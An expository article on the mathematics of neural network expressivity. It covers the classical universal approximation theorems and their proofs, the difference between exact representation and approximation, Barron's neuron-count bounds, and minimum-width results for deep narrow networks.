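# Universal approximation, expressivity and exact formulas in neural networks

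## What does it mean for a neural network to represent a function?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a simple one. It multiplies its inputs by adjustable constants, adds the results, passes the sums through a fixed curve, possibly repeats these steps several times, and outputs a number. Normally, a training algorithm adjusts the constants until the outputs match a set of examples. The theory of expressivity is about which functions a network of a given shape can compute exactly, and which it can only approximate, with the best possible constants, regardless of whether training would find them.

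The best-known results in this field are the universal approximation theorems, which mathematicians began to prove in the late 1980s. Roughly, a network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. A network can come close to a function without being equal to it, so the common summary "a neural network can represent any function" is misleading. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to find a formula such as x² or sin x inside a network. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth*, call the understanding of exact representation "much less mature" than that of approximation.

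### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs x = (x₁, …, x_d) by a number called a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and applies a fixed function σ of one variable, called the activation function, to the sum. Its output is σ(w·x + b), where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. A weighted sum plus a constant, such as w·x + b, is called an affine map, and its graph is a straight line when there is only one input.

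Put m neurons side by side, give them all the same input, and take a weighted sum of their outputs:

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), where j runs from 1 to m.

This is a network with one hidden layer, called hidden because its neurons are between the input and the output. Many authors add a constant c at the end, which changes little because a neuron with all weights zero already outputs the constant σ(b).

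A deeper network uses the outputs of one hidden layer as the inputs of the next. Write z₀ = x for the input and W_k for the table of weights in layer k. Each hidden layer then computes

z_k = σ(W_k z_(k−1) + b_k), for k = 1, …, L,

with σ acting on each coordinate separately, and a last affine map turns z_L into the output. So affine maps and activations alternate, with an affine map at both ends. The name for this design is a feedforward network, since nothing loops back to an earlier layer.

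Depth is the number of hidden layers, here L. Width is the number of neurons in the widest hidden layer. A network with hidden layers of four, three and four neurons therefore has depth three and width four. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) also count depth this way in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, but warn that many authors include the output layer. Zhao (2026), for instance, uses "depth-two" for the one-hidden-layer formula above in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Comparing theorems about depth therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

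Three activation functions come up again and again:

- ReLU(t) = max(0, t), short for "rectified linear unit". It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, so its graph is two straight pieces with a corner at 0.
- sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a smooth S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.
- tanh(t) = (e^t − e^(−t))/(e^t + e^(−t)), the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1.

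Since tanh(t) = 2·sigmoid(2t) − 1, rescaling the weights and shifting the constants turns a tanh network into a sigmoid network of the same width and depth. The ReLU has smooth variants, such as the SiLU, t/(1 + e^(−t)), which follows the ReLU closely except near the corner.

The activation has to be nonlinear because composing affine maps only gives another affine map. For example, applying 2x + 1 and then 3y − 5 gives 3(2x + 1) − 5 = 6x − 2. Without a nonlinear activation, a network of any depth is therefore a single affine map, and affine maps cannot represent some very simple functions. The standard example is "exclusive or", which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Any affine map g satisfies g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0), but for exclusive or the left side is 0 and the right side is 2, so no affine map can represent it.

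### An exact case by hand

One hidden layer of two ReLU neurons computes the absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

At x = −3 the neurons output ReLU(−3) = 0 and ReLU(3) = 3, which add up to 3. At x = 2 they output 2 and 0, which add up to 2. At every input, one neuron outputs |x| and the other outputs zero, so their sum is exactly |x|. In the general formula, this network has m = 2, weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, both biases zero, and a₁ = a₂ = 1.

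The same two neurons can compute "exclusive or", since for inputs of 0 or 1, |x − y| is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the identity max(x, y) = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x − y), which computes the larger of two numbers with three neurons. The first two terms sum to y, and the last adds x − y when x is larger.

An exact representation of a function f is a single finite network with fixed weights whose output equals f(x) for every x in a stated domain. Averkov and colleagues use this definition with all of Euclidean space as the domain. The domain should be stated each time because a function can be easier to represent on a smaller one. For example, |x| equals x on the positive numbers, so one neuron can represent it there.

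Exactness also depends on the activation. No finite sigmoid network equals |x| on an interval around 0, because sums and compositions of smooth functions are smooth and |x| has a corner. Petersen and Zech set as an exercise the stronger result that if a ReLU network and a sigmoid network compute the same function on the whole space, that function is constant. The function is piecewise affine because a ReLU network computes it, and smooth because a sigmoid network does. It therefore has no corners between its pieces, so it is affine. Sigmoid networks also have bounded output, and a bounded affine function on the whole space is constant.

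Different weights can produce the same function. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 0.4·ReLU(2.5x) + 0.8·ReLU(−1.25x) both equal |x|. For this reason, *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses "network" for the list of weights and biases and "realization" for the function they produce. Most authors use "network" for both. A claim that a function "has depth one" means that at least one network of depth one computes it.

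### Measuring how close two functions are

We need a distance between functions to say that a network comes close to a target. The usual choice is the uniform error, the largest gap |f(x) − g(x)| between two functions f and g on a chosen region.

On the interval from 0 to 1, the single neuron ReLU(x) approximates x² by the line x, with a maximum error of ¼ at x = ½. With two neurons, the function ½·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − ½) follows two straight segments that meet the parabola at 0, ½ and 1, which reduces the maximum error to 1/16. With n segments of equal width and one neuron for each, the error is 1/(4n²), so a hundred neurons reduce it to 1/40,000. None of these networks has zero error, but this doesn't settle whether some other finite network does.

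Another way to measure distance is to average the gap, or its square, over the region. This average can be small even when the uniform error is large. In an example of the kind Petersen and Zech use, the two-neuron network ReLU(nx + 1) − ReLU(nx) approximates the function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The network equals 0 up to x = −1/n, then rises steeply to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. The area between the two graphs is 1/(2n), so the average error tends to 0 as n grows. The uniform error stays at 1, because just to the left of the jump the network is already near 1 while the target is still 0. Zhao points out that average error under the distribution of the data is closer to what statisticians care about, but a function can have a small average error and still behave badly in regions where data rarely fall. Uniform error is the natural measure for questions about exact formulas, so from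 here on "approximation" means uniform approximation unless stated otherwise.

The region also matters. Theorems about uniform approximation normally assume a compact set, which in ordinary space means one that is bounded and contains its own boundary, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints, or a solid cube with its faces. The whole number line is unbounded, and the largest gap there between a sigmoid network with one hidden layer and the function x is infinite, because the network's output can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of its output weights. The interval 0 < x ≤ 1 is bounded but lacks its boundary point 0. The function 1/x is continuous on this interval but grows without limit near 0, while every network with a continuous activation stays bounded. On a compact set, every continuous function is bounded, and for any tolerance there is one grid spacing fine enough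 for the entire set. Zhao names this last fact as the basis of many constructive proofs.

A family of functions is universal if, for every continuous target, every compact set and every tolerance ε > 0, some member of the family approximates the target with uniform error below ε on that set. Such a family is also called dense in the continuous functions. Universality is a property of the whole family, such as all ReLU networks with one hidden layer and any number of neurons. Different targets and tolerances may need different members, and a smaller ε may require a larger network.

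Polynomials are also universal approximators, as Petersen and Zech show from a classical theorem of analysis, but no polynomial equals |x| on an interval around 0. A polynomial that equals x at all the positive points of the interval equals x everywhere, so it is negative to the left of 0, where |x| is positive. ReLU networks and polynomials can both approximate |x| on the interval to any accuracy, but only ReLU networks can represent it exactly.

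### Ever closer, and equal

Decimals show the same difference between approximating a number and representing it exactly. The decimals 0.3, 0.33 and 0.333 approach 1/3, and with n digits the remaining distance is 1/(3·10ⁿ). Finite decimals are dense in the real numbers, so some lie within any given tolerance of 1/3, but none equals 1/3, because then some power of ten would be divisible by three. Other numbers, such as ½ = 0.5, are finite decimals. Which numbers have a finite expansion depends on the building blocks, which here are powers of ten. In base three, which uses powers of three instead, 1/3 is written as 0.1.

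Similarly, a universal family contains a network for each tolerance, but each new tolerance may require a different, larger network. An exact representation is a single network that meets every tolerance. The infinite decimal 0.333… equals 1/3, but only as the limit of a sequence, and the limit of a sequence of networks need not be a network. For example, as the ramp above gets steeper, it converges in the averaged sense to a function with a jump, which no ReLU network can have.

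Unlike a decimal, which needs more digits to get closer to its target, a network can sometimes get closer without more neurons. The ramp had two neurons throughout, and it improved as its weights grew. Kassing (2026), in *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property*, surveys functions that networks of a fixed size can approximate as closely as we like but never equal. One example is x², for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation such as tanh.

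### Four questions about one target

Suppose the target is x² on the interval from −1 to 1. Someone who asks whether a neural network can "learn" or "represent" it may have any of these questions in mind:

1. Can some network approximate x² to any given accuracy?
2. Can some finite network equal x² at every point of the interval?
3. Will training find such a network?
4. Can a person read the formula x² off the result?

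A network that equals the target also approximates it. Beyond that, a yes to one question settles very little about the others.

To say that a network can approximate a function, or equal it exactly, is to say that suitable weights exist. A proof that they exist may give no practical way to find them. Mukherjee and Talukdar therefore keep their survey of approximation separate from optimization (how an algorithm finds good weights) and generalization (how well the trained network does on new inputs). In a 2024 MIT lecture, Jeremy Bernstein described the three as pieces of one puzzle: whether a network that fits the data exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data.

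The question about training includes the last two of these pieces, since an algorithm has only finitely many examples. Suppose the examples are the values of x² at −1, 0 and 1, which are 1, 0 and 1. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so it fits all three exactly but differs from x² by ¼ at x = ½. This error can't be detected from those three examples. More examples leave less room for such errors but don't rule them out.

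Even when an exact solution exists, training can stop just short of it. For example, a network trained to compute |x| might end up computing 0.9998·ReLU(x) + 1.0003·ReLU(−x). Its error is at most 0.0003 on the interval from −1 to 1, which is good enough for nearly any practical purpose. But it is still a different function from |x|, and its error keeps growing in proportion to |x| outside that interval.

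Any network can be written as a formula by putting all its weights into one long expression, but people who want to read a formula off a network want a short one in familiar operations, which the weights seldom provide. Petersen and Zech note that deep networks often remain "black boxes" even to someone who knows every weight and bias. A reader can work out that the two-neuron network 0.4·ReLU(2.5x) + 0.8·ReLU(−1.25x) equals |x|, but nobody does this by eye for thousands of neurons in several layers. One can also find a formula from a network that only approximates it. For example, outputs of 0.2499 at x = 0.5 and 0.8101 at x = 0.9 may well lead someone to guess x².

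## What do the universal approximation theorems prove?

Between 1988 and 1993, mathematicians settled whether networks can approximate x² to any given accuracy, and they settled it for every other continuous function as well. Their theorems share one conclusion about networks with a single hidden layer:

For every continuous function f on a compact set K and every ε > 0, one can choose a number of neurons m and weights a_j, w_j, b_j such that |f(x) − Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j)| < ε for every x in K.

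The theorems differ in their conditions on the activation σ. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, proved the conclusion for every σ that is continuous, bounded, not constant and never decreasing. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, needed only a "squashing function", which never decreases and has the limits 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right, but need not be continuous. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, required continuity and the same two limits but allowed σ to go up and down in between.

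The activation doesn't have to be S-shaped either. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, proved that any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation works, including the sine and the bell curve e^(−t²). The ReLU is unbounded, so Hornik's theorem doesn't cover it directly. But ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 and meets all the conditions, so a pair of ReLU neurons can replace each ramp neuron. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved that for a continuous activation σ, networks with one hidden layer are universal if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Their theorem also allows discontinuous activations, as long as σ is bounded on every bounded interval and its discontinuities, together with their limit points, have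 total length zero.

### A staircase in one dimension

The easiest case to prove has one input and a step activation H, with H(t) = 0 for negative t and H(t) = 1 otherwise. Mukherjee and Talukdar give the proof for a function f on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant C, which means that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y| for all x and y, so the graph is never steeper than C.

1. Let m = ⌈C/ε⌉, which is C/ε rounded up, and mark the points t_j = j/m for j = 0, …, m − 1.
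2. Use one neuron H(x − t_j) for each point. It switches on when x reaches t_j and stays on.
3. Give the neuron at t_0 = 0 the output weight f(0). Give every later one the weight f(t_j) − f(t_(j−1)), the change in f since the previous point.
4. At a given x, let t_ℓ be the last marked point at or before x. The active neurons are those from t_0 to t_ℓ, and their weights add up to f(t_ℓ), because all the other terms cancel.
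5. Since x is at most 1/m beyond t_ℓ, f(x) differs from f(t_ℓ) by at most C/m, which is at most ε.

On this interval the slope of x² is at most 2, so C = 2, and a tolerance of 0.01 gives 200 neurons. The error is largest at x = 1, where the network outputs (199/200)² = 0.990025, which is 0.009975 too low. The formula ⌈C/ε⌉ gives more neurons than necessary. Fifty steps of unequal width, at heights 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, also stay within 0.01 of x². Five ReLU neurons do too, because the error formula for n straight segments, 1/(4n²), gives 0.01 when n = 5.

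Steep sigmoids can replace the steps. In the network for x², replacing each H(x − t_j) with sigmoid(4000(x − t_j)) adds only about 0.005 to the error, because at any x at most one of these neurons is noticeably between 0 and 1. That neuron differs from its step by at most ½, and its output weight is below 0.01. The same staircase works for a continuous f with no Lipschitz constant if the grid is fine enough.

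In the theorem, "for every ε" comes before "there is a network", so the network may change with ε. For x², the staircase takes 200 neurons at ε = 0.01, 2,000 at 0.001 and 2 million at 0.000001. None of these networks equals x², because each is flat between its steps. If the two phrases were reversed, the statement would mean that a single network represents the function exactly.

Also, no fixed number of neurons is enough for every target, at least for step neurons. The function sin(2πkx) has k crests and k troughs between 0 and 1. A staircase that approximates this function with error below 1 must be positive at the crests and negative at the troughs, so it changes sign at least 2k − 1 times and needs at least one neuron for each change.

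### Cybenko's argument by contradiction

Staircases are harder to build with several inputs. With two inputs, a step neuron H(w·x + b) jumps along a line across the square, so it can't raise the output in just one small cell. Products of steps could do it, but the network only adds its neurons' weighted outputs. Cybenko avoided having to construct an approximation by assuming that the networks can't approximate some continuous function and deriving a contradiction.

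Let R be the set of all functions on the unit cube that networks with one hidden layer and a given continuous sigmoidal activation can approximate to any accuracy. Sums and multiples of functions in R are also in R, because two networks side by side form a single network. If R lacks some continuous function, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic result of functional analysis, there is a measurement L that assigns a number to every continuous function, preserves sums and multiples, and is zero on all of R but not zero everywhere. Similarly, a plane through the origin doesn't fill three-dimensional space, so some direction is perpendicular to it. The component in that direction is zero for every vector in the plane but not for every vector in the space.

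By the Riesz representation theorem, every such measurement is an integral, L(h) = ∫ h dμ, where μ is a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube. Since every single neuron is in R,

∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ = 0 for all weights w and biases b.

Cybenko then showed that this forces μ to be zero.

For any c, the function σ(λ(w·x + b) + c) is also a neuron. As λ grows, it tends to 1 where w·x + b is positive, to 0 where it is negative, and to σ(c) on the boundary. The neurons stay bounded, so the integral of the limit is the limit of the integrals (the bounded convergence theorem). Hence the mass on the positive side plus σ(c) times the mass on the boundary is zero. As c goes to −∞, σ(c) goes to 0, so the positive side has zero mass. Letting c go to +∞ then shows that the boundary has zero mass too.

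So the part of the cube on either side of any flat cut has total mass zero under μ. The strip between two parallel cuts is the difference of two such parts, so it also has mass zero, and therefore every staircase function of w·x has integral zero. Staircases approximate cosines and sines on a bounded interval, as in the one-dimensional proof, so ∫ cos(w·x) dμ and ∫ sin(w·x) dμ are zero for every w. These integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ, which determines μ, so μ is zero. Then L is also zero, which contradicts the choice of L.

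Cybenko called an activation "discriminatory" if μ = 0 is the only signed measure under which every neuron has integral zero. Hornik later proved that every bounded, nonconstant activation is discriminatory and reused the rest of Cybenko's argument. Neither proof constructs a network that approximates a given target function.

### Why only polynomials fail

If σ is a polynomial of degree k, then σ(w·x + b) has degree at most k for any weights, and so does any sum of such neurons. Adding neurons to the one hidden layer can't raise the degree. For the activation t², one can even calculate how far off the networks must be. Every polynomial g of degree at most 2 satisfies

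g(1) − 3g(2/3) + 3g(1/3) − g(0) = 0,

while for x³ the same combination equals 2/9. If g were within e of x³ at all four points, the two combinations could differ by at most (1 + 3 + 3 + 1)e = 8e. So e is at least 1/36, and no network with this activation and one hidden layer gets closer than that to x³ on the interval from 0 to 1, even with a billion neurons. In Cybenko's terms, the masses 1, −3, 3 and −1 at these four points form a nonzero μ for which every neuron has integral zero.

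For the other direction, Leshno and colleagues begin with a smooth σ and one input. The difference quotient [σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h is a network of two neurons. As h shrinks, it tends to the derivative with respect to w, which is xσ′(wx + b). At w = 0, this is x times the constant σ′(b). With the sigmoid and h = 0.1, 40·sigmoid(x/10) − 20 equals x to within 0.001 on the interval from −1 to 1. Similarly, k + 1 neurons can approximate x^k·σ^(k)(b), where σ^(k) is the k-th derivative. If σ is not a polynomial, every k has a bias b where σ^(k)(b) is not zero, because a function whose k-th derivative is zero everywhere is a polynomial. So the networks can approximate every power of x and hence every polynomial. They can therefore approximate every continuous function, because polynomials can by Weierstrass's theorem.

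The proof needs one more step for activations with corners or jumps, such as the ReLU. Leshno and colleagues smooth σ by averaging it over small shifts. Networks can approximate the smoothed function because an average over shifts is close to a finite sum of shifted neurons. The derivative argument then applies to any smoothed version that is not a polynomial. There is one unless σ itself equals a polynomial outside a set of length zero.

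A proof for one input extends to several inputs because sums of functions of the form g(a·x), each depending on a single weighted sum of the inputs, can approximate every continuous function. For example, cos x · cos y equals ½cos(x + y) + ½cos(x − y). A network can then approximate each one-variable function g separately.

The biases are necessary too. Without them, networks with a sine activation are sums of functions sin(wx), which are all zero at x = 0, where cos x is 1, so the error there is always 1. A bias of π/2 fixes this, because sin(x + π/2) = cos x. Mukherjee and Talukdar note that Pinkus, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, later attributed the criterion to a 1944 work by Schwartz.

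### What does not follow

Cybenko wrote that requiring exact representation of a given continuous function is "asking for too much". Funahashi explained why for networks built from the sigmoid. The sigmoid is analytic, meaning a power series represents it near every point. These networks are therefore analytic too, but most continuous functions are not. Exact agreement at finitely many points is much easier. For any n distinct points and any values at them, Hornik and colleagues constructed a network with n hidden neurons that has exactly those values there, though the construction does not limit its error between the points.

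The theorems also don't cover inputs outside K. The staircase for x² stays at 0.990025 for every x above 1, so at x = 3 it is too low by about 8. Experiments are needed to determine how trained networks behave outside their training data.

On the whole number line, uniform approximation is usually impossible. A sigmoid network with one input and one hidden layer levels off at both ends, so its uniform error for sin x, which keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, is at least 1. The continuous functions that such networks can approximate uniformly on the whole line are exactly those that level off at both ends. But Hornik proved that, with any bounded, nonconstant activation, networks can make the mean squared error over the entire space as small as desired, provided that the inputs follow a fixed probability distribution and the target's mean square under that distribution is finite. For example,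 if x has a normal distribution, sigmoid networks can approximate x² in this sense. Their error is still unbounded on the line, but very large inputs are so rare that they hardly affect the average.

The theorems also don't provide a way to find the weights. The staircase construction gives explicit weights, but computing them requires the value of f at every grid point. Hornik and colleagues concluded that failures in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden neurons, or a target that the inputs don't determine. This is correct, but these causes cover almost everything that goes wrong in practice. They also concluded that the early successes of neural networks were "not just flukes", which is a weaker inference. Polynomials and finite sums of sines and cosines are also universal, so universality can't explain why networks would do better than either.

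### How many neurons it takes

None of the proofs from 1989 bounds the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy. Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". He based this on the curse of dimensionality, in which the resources needed for an approximation tend to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

A grid construction shows why the number of neurons can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose that f has d inputs between 0 and 1, and that moving each input by at most 1/200 changes f by at most 0.005. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction that divides the input cube into cells of side 1/200 and approximates f with an average error of at most 0.01. It uses on the order of 200^d ReLU neurons in two hidden layers, which is about 40,000 for two inputs and 10²³ for ten.

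Smoother targets need fewer neurons. Mukherjee and Talukdar quote a theorem by Kohler and Langer (2021) for targets with d inputs and about p derivatives. It shows that ReLU networks whose width grows like M^d can reach a uniform error that shrinks like M^(−2p), so the width for an error of ε grows like ε^(−d/(2p)). With ten inputs and five derivatives, the width grows only like 1/ε, but the constant factor is more than 3 × 10¹⁰. These counts come from particular constructions, so smaller networks may exist.

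Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a large class of targets for which the exponent doesn't depend on the dimension. The condition concerns how f breaks up into waves. Write

f(x) = ∫ e^(iw·x) f̃(w) dw,

where f̃(w) is the amplitude of the wave with frequency vector w, and define

C_f = ∫ |w| |f̃(w)| dw,

the total amplitude with each wave weighted by its frequency. If C_f is finite, then for every m there is a network with m sigmoidal neurons and a constant term whose mean squared error on the ball of radius r is at most (2rC_f)²/m. This holds for any probability distribution of inputs on the ball. The root-mean-square error therefore shrinks like m^(−1/2) in every dimension, and halving the bound takes four times as many neurons.

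For the bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2) with d inputs, C_f is at most √d. On the ball of radius 1 with ten inputs, the bound on the mean squared error is 40/m, so 400,000 neurons are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.01, and four million are enough with a hundred inputs.

The proof uses random sampling. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Each wave is a function of the single number w·x, so staircases can approximate it. Barron used this to show that f(x) − f(0) is a limit of weighted averages of neurons, each bounded in size by 2rC_f. Drawing m neurons at random, with probabilities given by those weights, and taking their unweighted average gives an expected squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/m, so at least one draw meets this bound.

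This gives networks an advantage over polynomials that universality alone doesn't. Suppose someone chooses m functions in advance, such as polynomials up to some degree, and adjusts only their output weights. Barron proved that for any such choice, there is a target with C_f below a given bound whose best approximation has a root-mean-square error of at least order m^(−1/d) on the unit cube. With ten inputs, halving this lower bound takes 1,024 times as many functions. Networks avoid this limit because their inner weights can also be adjusted to fit the target.

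Makovoz later improved the network rate to m^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)), with matching lower bounds, according to Mukherjee and Talukdar. With one input variable (d = 1) this is 1/m, the same rate as the staircase, and with many it is close to Barron's rate. Barron's theorem bounds average error, but he cites later work that extends it to uniform error.

The theorem's usefulness in high dimensions depends on C_f, which can grow exponentially with d. Barron expects this growth for most functions that depend only on the distance from the origin, though the Gaussian (bell-shaped) function is an exception. The theorem covers all polynomials on bounded sets and every function with enough continuous derivatives (seven are enough for ten inputs), but C_f can be large even for functions with that many derivatives.

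Finding the network is a separate problem. Building on work by Jones, Barron showed that adding neurons one at a time and optimizing only the newest still achieves the same bound. But each step still requires a search over all possible neurons, and in 1993 he knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks for this class of functions in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

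## How wide and how deep must a network be to approximate well?

The classical theorems fix the depth at one hidden layer and let the width grow. Since 2017, several groups have studied networks with fixed width and unlimited depth. They found that a network needs a minimum width to be universal, however many layers it has, and that this minimum depends mainly on the number of inputs and outputs. A universal network needs only one hidden layer, but more layers can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy.

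### Narrow networks of unlimited depth

A deep, narrow network can do the work of a wide one by computing its neurons one after another. Take any network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and d inputs between 0 and 1. A network with m hidden layers of width d + 2 can compute the same function on this cube:

- In every layer, d neurons copy the inputs. The ReLU leaves them unchanged because they are not negative.
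- Another neuron in layer j computes ReLU(w_j·x + b_j), the j-th neuron of the original network.
- The last neuron keeps a running total of the earlier neurons' weighted outputs, plus a constant large enough to keep the total positive.

Since ReLU networks with one hidden layer are universal, ReLU networks of width d + 2 are universal too.

Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, reduced the width to d + 1 by using a single neuron both to compute and to store. Each layer of their network replaces a stored value y by the larger of y and an affine function ℓ(x), using the identity

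max(y, ℓ(x)) = ℓ(x) + ReLU(y − ℓ(x)),

or by the smaller of the two, using a similar identity. For x² on the interval from 0 to 1, maxima are enough. The tangent to the parabola at a is 2ax − a², which is (x − a)² too low at x. The largest of the five tangents at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 is therefore within 0.01 of x² everywhere on the interval. Four hidden layers of two neurons compute this maximum, with x in one neuron and the running maximum in the other.

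Hanin and Sellke proved that long enough chains of maxima and minima approximate every continuous function f on a compact set. If the inputs can move by a distance δ before f changes by ε, their construction takes on the order of (1/δ)^(d+1) layers for d ≥ 2 inputs. With ten inputs and δ = 1/200, that is about 10²⁵ layers, so fixing the width doesn't avoid the curse of dimensionality.

### Contours that cannot close

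With d inputs and one output, d + 1 is the exact minimum width for ReLU networks, because Hanin and Sellke also showed that width d is too small. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, proved the same for a broad class of activations that includes the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. Johnson's proof uses level sets, which are the sets of points where a function takes one particular value. For example, the level sets of x² + y² are circles around the origin.

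Consider a network with two inputs and any number of hidden layers of width 2. Suppose for now that its activation is one-to-one, meaning that it never takes the same value twice, and that each layer's weight matrix is invertible.

1. Different inputs then give different outputs in every hidden layer. Together, the hidden layers bend and stretch the plane onto some region of the plane without tearing or folding it.
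2. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last two neurons. Within that region, its level sets are therefore pieces of straight lines.
3. A piece of a straight line can't close into a loop, and these pieces have no endpoints inside the region. Undoing the bending gives curves in the input plane that don't close or end either, so they run off to infinity.
4. The ReLU is not one-to-one, but bending its flat part very slightly makes it so. A tiny change also makes any weights invertible. Every ReLU network of width 2 is therefore a limit of networks whose contours all run off to infinity.

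This gives a lower bound on the error for x² + y² on the disc of radius 1. Suppose a network of width 2 is within e of the target on the whole disc, and let v be its output at the center. The target is 0 there, so v is at most e. The network's contour through the center has to leave the disc, so the output is also v somewhere on the edge. The target is 1 on the edge, so v is at least 1 − e. Hence e is at least ½, and the limit in step 4 doesn't change this bound. The constant function ½ also has a maximum error of ½, so no network of width 2, whatever its depth, has a smaller maximum error on this target than a constant.

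A ReLU network with one input and width 1 is monotone, so its value at 0 lies between its values at −1 and 1. Its error in approximating x² on the interval from −1 to 1 is therefore also at least ½.

Johnson illustrated the theorem by training two networks on points in the plane, with one class in the middle and the other in a ring around it. In the network with six hidden layers of width 2, the boundary between the classes narrowed to a neck but never closed. In the other network, which had a single hidden layer of three neurons, the boundary formed a closed loop.

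*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) extended the lower bound of d + 1 to every continuous monotone activation, including e^t, which grows too fast for Johnson's conditions. Ren and Lim also tested networks of width 3 on points from two interlocked rings in space. Over 30 runs at each depth, ReLU networks never classified more than 92.8% of the held-out points correctly. The best runs reached 100% with GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that dips below zero before it rises.

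GELU networks can get around the obstacle because a non-monotone activation can fold space. In the plane, replacing x by |x| folds a ring along its diameter into a half-ring, which no longer encloses the disc in its middle. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also lets ReLU networks fold space, because |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x). In Ren and Lim's experiment, ReLU networks with skip connections reached 100% in their best run at every depth from three to eight. Hanin and Sellke point out that if every layer can receive the original inputs and send its result straight to the output, networks with layers of width 1 are universal. The minimum-width theorems therefore apply only to networks where each layer feeds only the next.

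### Average error and several outputs

The minimum width is often smaller for average error than for maximum error. Kim, Min and Park (2023) proved in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* that the minimum width on a cube for ReLU networks with d inputs and q outputs is the largest of d, q and 2. For two inputs and one output, this is 2 instead of 3. In the disc example, the contour through the center still has to leave the disc, but it can leave through a corridor so thin that errors there hardly affect the average.

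The minimum width is larger again on the whole space. In *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, Pu, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved that width d + 4 is enough to make the total gap ∫|f − g| between a target f and a network g as small as desired, provided ∫|f| is finite. With width d or less, the gap is either infinite or exactly ∫|f|, the same as for the constant 0. This is because almost every point lies on a ray along which such a network is constant, so a nonzero output continues to infinity. The argument doesn't carry over to a cube, where the ray soon reaches the boundary.

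*Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) showed that the exact minimum width on the whole space is max(d + 1, q). Earlier constructions used d neurons to carry the inputs and q more to build the outputs. The paper's construction instead packs all the inputs into a single number. For example, 0.625 and 0.25 are 0.101 and 0.010 in binary, which join to give 0.101010. One part of the network maps this number to a code for the desired outputs, and another part unpacks the code. Cutting off binary digits requires jumps, which ReLU networks can only approximate with steep ramps. The ramps give wrong values on thin strips, which add little to the average error but can keep the uniform error large.

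With several outputs, uniform approximation can take still more width. A network with one input and two outputs traces a curve in the plane as the input varies. If the width is 2 and the activation is one-to-one, different inputs give different outputs, so the curve never crosses itself. It can't closely approximate a figure eight, because any curve close enough to a figure eight also crosses itself. With a third neuron, the curve can pass over itself in three dimensions, and the last affine map projects it onto the plane. Park and colleagues proved that ReLU networks need width 3 in this case. Kim and colleagues generalized the lower bound to width q + 1 when d < q ≤ 2d, for activations that one-to-one functions can approximate uniformly.

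Cai (2022) proved in *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* that the minimum width is at least the larger of d and q, whatever the activation. If the first layer has only d − 1 neurons, the input can move in some direction without changing any of them, so the network is constant along that direction. With only q − 1 neurons in the last hidden layer, all outputs lie in a flat subset of the output space, such as a line in the plane.

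For average error on a cube, most of the common activations achieve this bound. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves this for all "squashable" activations, provided that d and q are not both 1. An activation is squashable if a chain of single neurons using it can approximate both the identity function and a step function. Every non-affine analytic function is squashable, including the sigmoid, the sine and t². Polynomial activations fail with one hidden layer but work here because each additional layer raises the degree of the output.

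The table lists exact minimum widths. Leaky ReLU, ELU and SELU are variants of the ReLU that replace its flat part with a gentle slope or an exponential curve. The entry for two inputs and two outputs comes from Hwang (2023). *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) lists it alongside its own results.

| Error | Activation | Inputs | Outputs | Minimum width | Source |
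|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, whole space | ReLU | d | q | max(d + 1, q) | Park and colleagues |
| Average, cube | ReLU | d | q | max(d, q, 2) | Kim and colleagues |
| Average, cube | sigmoid, tanh, sine, t² | d | q (not both 1) | max(d, q) | Shin and colleagues |
| Uniform, cube | ReLU | d | 1 | d + 1 | Hanin and Sellke |
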